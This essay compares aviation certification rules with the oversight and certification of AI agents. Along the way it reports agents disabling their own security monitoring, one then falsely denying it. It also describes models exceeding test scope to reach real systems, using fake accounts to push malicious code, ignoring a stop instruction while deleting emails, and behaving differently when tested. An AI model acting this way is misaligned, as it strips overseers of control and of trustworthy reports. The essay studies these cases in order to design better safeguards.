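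Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode missed, and 110 dangerous commands got past both. Requiring a tester's approval on top of auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These results are striking, but Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. The comparison also leaves out how often each would have blocked a harmless command. Auto mode is weaker protection than the run-time assurance on the F-16 because auto mode's monitor is a learned model. In tests with deliberate attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier still missed 7% after improvements.

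Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The mode may not explain the whole difference, because users may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic still recommends for important changes to live systems. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode instead, and auto mode would be a clear improvement for those users.

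People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of such actions. They had far fewer requests to read than a typical developer, and the requests were in plain language. But the actions also differed from those in Anthropic's test, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to fatigue alone.

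Yan had other participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants explicitly approved 133. Setting rules in advance may reduce the number of requests, but people who aren't ready to give a firm answer still have to make most of the decisions later.

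Independent research suggests that professionals know they skim agents' permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

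Developers who are careful in other ways don't seem much more careful about approving agents' actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and face more requests. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample represents developers in general.

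Some requests also give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing cause in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. The largest group, 80 reports, involved users who had switched to automatic approval, but 31 involved requests that showed a command and not its effects. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Even a clear description of one action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge the action may be elsewhere. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each be acceptable, unless the agent puts the list in the email.

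### The OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened systems that monitor for misbehaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI had published the month before, set out how it would report such cases.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the first agent was working on a repair on 3 October when it disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and it treated this instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent migrating a program removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

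Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, and both interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, presumably meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but that it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company hasn't ruled out that the agents tend to evade monitoring. The company had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring switched off.

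According to OpenAI, these agents gained authority through how they interpreted an instruction, not because somebody chose a more autonomous mode, so a log of mode changes would not have recorded it. Whoever told the first agent not to send messages probably just didn't want it to bother colleagues, and didn't mean to permit anything else. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between what an agent is technically able to do and what the user intended. These differed in both OpenAI cases.

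Ordinary language is also an unreliable way to restrict an agent. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and continued after the researcher told it to stop. In Claude Code, the classifier enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but it finds them by rereading the conversation. A limit can therefore be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action in every mode.

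Claude Code has a stricter permission rule. To approve a blocked action, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally applies only once. Under such a rule, an instruction not to send messages could not have authorised an agent to turn off security alerts.

Stricter rules like these would help if OpenAI's agents had misread their instructions. If the agents tend to evade monitoring, they might find another reason to disable it, so engineers would have to block their access to the monitor. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for its models to disable, which should help in either case. The false denial is a separate problem, because users need another record to check an agent's account of what it did. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

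## Which certification rules carry over to AI agents

An aircraft maker needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a design, but companies generally release AI agents without such approval. Researchers have proposed certificates for agents, and European regulators have begun to classify AI by how much it does without people. These schemes provide little guidance on agents that switch between human and autonomous control while they work, so the existing rules for aircraft and cars are worth trying.

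### Schemes for grading autonomy

The proposal closest to an aircraft certificate treats autonomy as a design choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. On this definition, a program that does sums unsupervised all day has high autonomy, although it can do very little. A much more capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action. The levels depend on the user's role:

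| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides | Stays in control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
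| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or plans something consequential | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Can read the logs and shut it off |

Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The third party could be a government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues only that the agent will not exceed a given level of autonomy. The third party would then run its own private tests.

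In one proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a person helps by giving approvals, then advice, then by doing part of the work, until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level. This works for an agent that stops and waits when nobody answers. But a reckless agent that never asks for anything might also fail alone and pass only once a person shared the work, so it would get a low level just because it was incompetent.

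The certificate would not guarantee that a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. It also sets only a maximum level of autonomy. A product like Claude Code would presumably be certified at the level of its least supervised mode, without any assessment of how it switches between modes. Feng and colleagues list smooth handovers as an open question.

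At least one later scheme, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), uses the same five roles. It is meant for companies rating the risks of agents they build for themselves. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes scales based on how well an agent performs tasks or on the agent's role instead of the user's, so a certifier would first have to choose a scale.

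EASA sorts aviation uses of AI into three levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it works in a team with a person, and at level 3 it decides and acts largely by itself. EASA divides level 3 according to whether a person can override the AI. Its first regulatory proposal on AI, from November 2025, covered only levels 1 and 2. Levels like these suit a system that always works the same way, but an agent that switches between manual and auto mode would not fit into just one.

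Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the rules for an AI system depend mainly on its purpose, although the Act defines such a system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk in any permission mode, while an agent that writes ordinary business software usually isn't. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

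### Evaluate every configuration

The FAA evaluates an OPA/UAS with and without a pilot on board because a pilot may mask faults. For an agent, the equivalent would be to test each permission mode with each set of tools, in each environment where customers will run it.

The FAA requires an inspection each time someone converts an OPA/UAS, and a similar rule for AI agents could cover the environment they run in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet. An inspection of the network might have found the mistake before the tests began.

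In another case, the connection was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

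In all these tests the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, so customers can't use the results to estimate how often the product they use would do such things. But anyone who had evaluated only that product would have learned nothing about the set-up that caused the harm.

The rule fails for AI agents because they can have too many configurations. An aircraft under the FAA's order has at most two. An agent with six permission modes, a sandbox that can be on or off, and ten optional tools would have 6 × 2 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288 configurations and about 151 million possible switches between them.

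Testers could try every pair of tools instead. Ten tools make 45 pairs, so six modes and two sandbox settings give 45 × 12 = 540 set-ups. This could catch an agent that reads a customer list with one tool and emails it with another, but not a problem that requires three tools. Testers also can't assume that the set-up with the most tools is the most dangerous, because an agent that lacks the right tool may improvise with a worse one. Developers who want a certificate might do better to offer fewer combinations.

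### Guarantee an immediate human override

The pilot on board an optionally piloted aircraft (OPA) must be able to cancel a remote or automated command at once, using ordinary force on the controls. Many AI agents have a stop key, and the AI Act sets a similar requirement for high-risk systems.

A cockpit would fail certification if its pilot had to ask the ground station to release the controls. This part of the aviation rule applies almost unchanged to AI agents. A user who can stop an agent only by sending it a message has the same problem, because the agent may continue anyway, as one did while deleting a safety researcher's emails. The stop key must therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools regardless of what the model does.

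Speed is a bigger difficulty. Suppose an agent takes an action every two seconds and its user needs ten seconds to read each one. After ten minutes the agent has taken 300 actions and the user has read 60. The user is now reading about something that happened eight minutes ago, and even a key that stops the agent instantly can't prevent the 240 actions the user hasn't read yet.

It is too late for good if nobody can undo them. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 240 unread actions would include about two that are permanent, such as a payment or an email to a customer. (The true number would depend heavily on the agent's job.)

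Stopping may also cause damage. A car can pull over, and an aircraft's backup can level the wings, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. Letting the agent finish might be safer. Engineers can reduce the risk from stopping by dividing the work into steps that either finish completely or leave everything as it was.

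For irreversible actions, requiring approval beforehand makes more sense than relying on an override. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. If the agent in the example paused only for irreversible actions, its user would get two or three requests in ten minutes and could read them properly. But the software has to identify those actions, and Feng and colleagues warn that this may be hard to do reliably. For instance, a routine-looking command to update a price list could trigger thousands of automatic orders.

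### Widen the permitted range step by step

The FAA can let an optionally piloted aircraft (OPA) use its remote system closer to the ground after successful tests higher up. A company could treat an agent similarly, letting it read files for a month, then edit them, then send messages and spend money. This would be a good way to find ordinary mistakes. For example, if the agent keeps confusing two customers' files, the company shouldn't let it send invoices to those customers.

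The method works only if good behaviour at one stage is evidence of good behaviour at the next. An autopilot's behaviour at 3,000 feet doesn't depend on whether someone is watching, but an AI model may respond to signs that it is being tested or that its work is being checked, and then behave differently once it has more freedom.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can safely observe a model in other situations, but they need any good behaviour they see there to carry over to the dangerous ones. Giving an agent more permissions and less supervision moves it towards those dangerous situations.

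There is reason to doubt that good behaviour in one context carries over reliably to others. Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. It reports that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is fairly strong evidence, since Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to want the training to work.

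The team also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. People who approve each new stage may therefore have less evidence to judge by with each new model, unless tools that inspect a model's internal activity improve quickly enough.

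METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They judged only the argument in Anthropic's internal report and did not run new tests on the models. Limited ability is a poor reason to give an agent wider permissions, because its next version will be more capable.

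Even improved results can be hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the UK incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected the evaluation. The improvement is a reason to widen their permissions only if it came from training.

A company can still gradually expand what an agent is allowed to do if it doesn't remove the supervision at the same time. The FAA relaxed its limits on night flying and landing but kept the pilot's override. A company could likewise let an agent send emails while a separate monitor continues to check them, and vary the checks so the agent can't easily predict when they will happen.

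### Record every change of mode

A Level 3 car must record when the driver was in control and when the system was. This rule should be easier to meet for AI agents than for cars, because agents already work through software that can save each command, and the record doesn't have to survive a collision.

The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring showed that a log of modes is not enough. The log also has to include what the agent could actually access. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, a log based on the instructions would have wrongly listed Claude as having no internet access.

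An AI agent may be able to tamper with the log, which an autopilot would not try to do. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating logging tools as critical to security. This means storing the log where the agent has no permission to write or delete anything.

Someone also has to read the transcripts. To look for more cases like its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million of them. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. The search found no other cases as serious, but the reviewer was a Claude model and might share a blind spot with the Claude models it reviewed.

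An earlier and much smaller search had missed the fourth incident. Anthropic found the relevant transcripts while preparing material for METR. A complete log is therefore much more useful if people outside the company can ask to see it.

### Retest after software changes

The FAA requires operators of some experimental aircraft to report and flight-test software changes that could affect safety. Feng and colleagues would similarly require a developer to renew a certificate after any change to the agent's technical specification or environment, with a quicker review for minor updates. The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification.

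This rule is badly needed for agents because a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight for every customer at once, and the new model may interpret the same instruction differently. Adding a tool can matter just as much, since an agent that could only suggest changes to a database poses a different risk once it can make them.

Retesting works only if the tests can still reveal a model's limits. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without developing harder tasks. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August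 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research are saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to be informative.

Run-time assurance could reduce retesting here too when an agent's model changes. If ordinary software stops the agent from reaching the payment system, testers only need to retest its behaviour within that barrier. This doesn't help with a barrier like Claude Code's auto mode, where the monitor is itself a learned model. It also assumes that the new model can't get through a barrier that stopped the old one, so testers should have each new model try to get through.

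### Who could certify an agent?

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as a check by an independent body that a system complies with regulations. It also found that most existing standards covered autonomy little or not at all. For AI agents, candidates for the independent body began moving into AI companies' offices in late 2026.

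Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require some redactions.

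OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

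Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

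Evaluators have good reason to want to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release misses harm that occurs while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. For similar reasons, aviation regulators have long certified factories and airlines as well as aircraft designs.

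METR's evaluators may have better access to the systems they assess than the FAA does. Under the order on optionally piloted aircraft, FAA specialists rely largely on what the applicant tells them, while METR's staff can look at Anthropic's systems directly. But METR's only power is to publish some of its findings, whereas the FAA can refuse, limit or suspend a certificate.

Two METR documents from 5 November show the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator who suspected this could have demanded more evidence before the company went on, whereas METR could only report its suspicion, almost four months after the date in question.

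The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check most of its reasons. The approval of Emergency Autoland was similarly opaque, though a public authority made that decision.

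Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, quoting METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but such rules don't cover social ties.

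Gyges is right about authority, but published criticism can still have an effect. In May 2026, METR published a review that found an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, along with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report (METR 2026). METR has also shown that one outside body can examine several rivals, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

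A government agency could make the certification decisions and leave much of the checking to evaluators, as the FAA does with industry experts. It would need a law that gives it real power to refuse certification. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that a bill the company drafted would set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Evaluators would also need better security, because their deep access makes them targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key gave access only to public models.

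### The case against certifying agents

The FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. An AI model certified on that timetable would be obsolete long before it was approved. Even METR's much faster review of Anthropic's July models appeared 16 weeks later, and by then METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Customers might have to choose between an approved agent and a better, possibly safer one.

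Testing would be expensive too. Feng and colleagues' full procedure takes five rounds to place an agent at level 1. For the 540 set-ups in the earlier example, that could mean 2,700 rounds, repeated after each significant update. Testers could skip some rounds by starting at the level they expect. A large company could probably pay for the rest, but a small one might not be able to, so certification could protect the biggest developers from competition.

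A certificate may also give users false confidence, leading them to read approval requests even less carefully than they do now. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) object more broadly in *Assured Autonomy* that overly strict requirements may keep the public safe today but stifle innovation and leave society exposed to future shocks. They also warn that requirements that are too weak put the public at risk immediately.

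These objections are strong against anything like a type certificate for a general-purpose agent, but weaker against a certificate for a particular use, such as paying a company's suppliers up to a fixed limit enforced by ordinary software. Evaluators would have far fewer configurations to test, and most small developers would never need the certificate.

Aviation's experimental certificate, which has an expiry date and limits flights to a restricted area, may be the better model. An agency could approve an agent for six months in a sandbox with named tools, and require a new application for any wider use. Because agents change quickly, the approval would go out of date sooner, but so would any evidence a company relied on without the agency.
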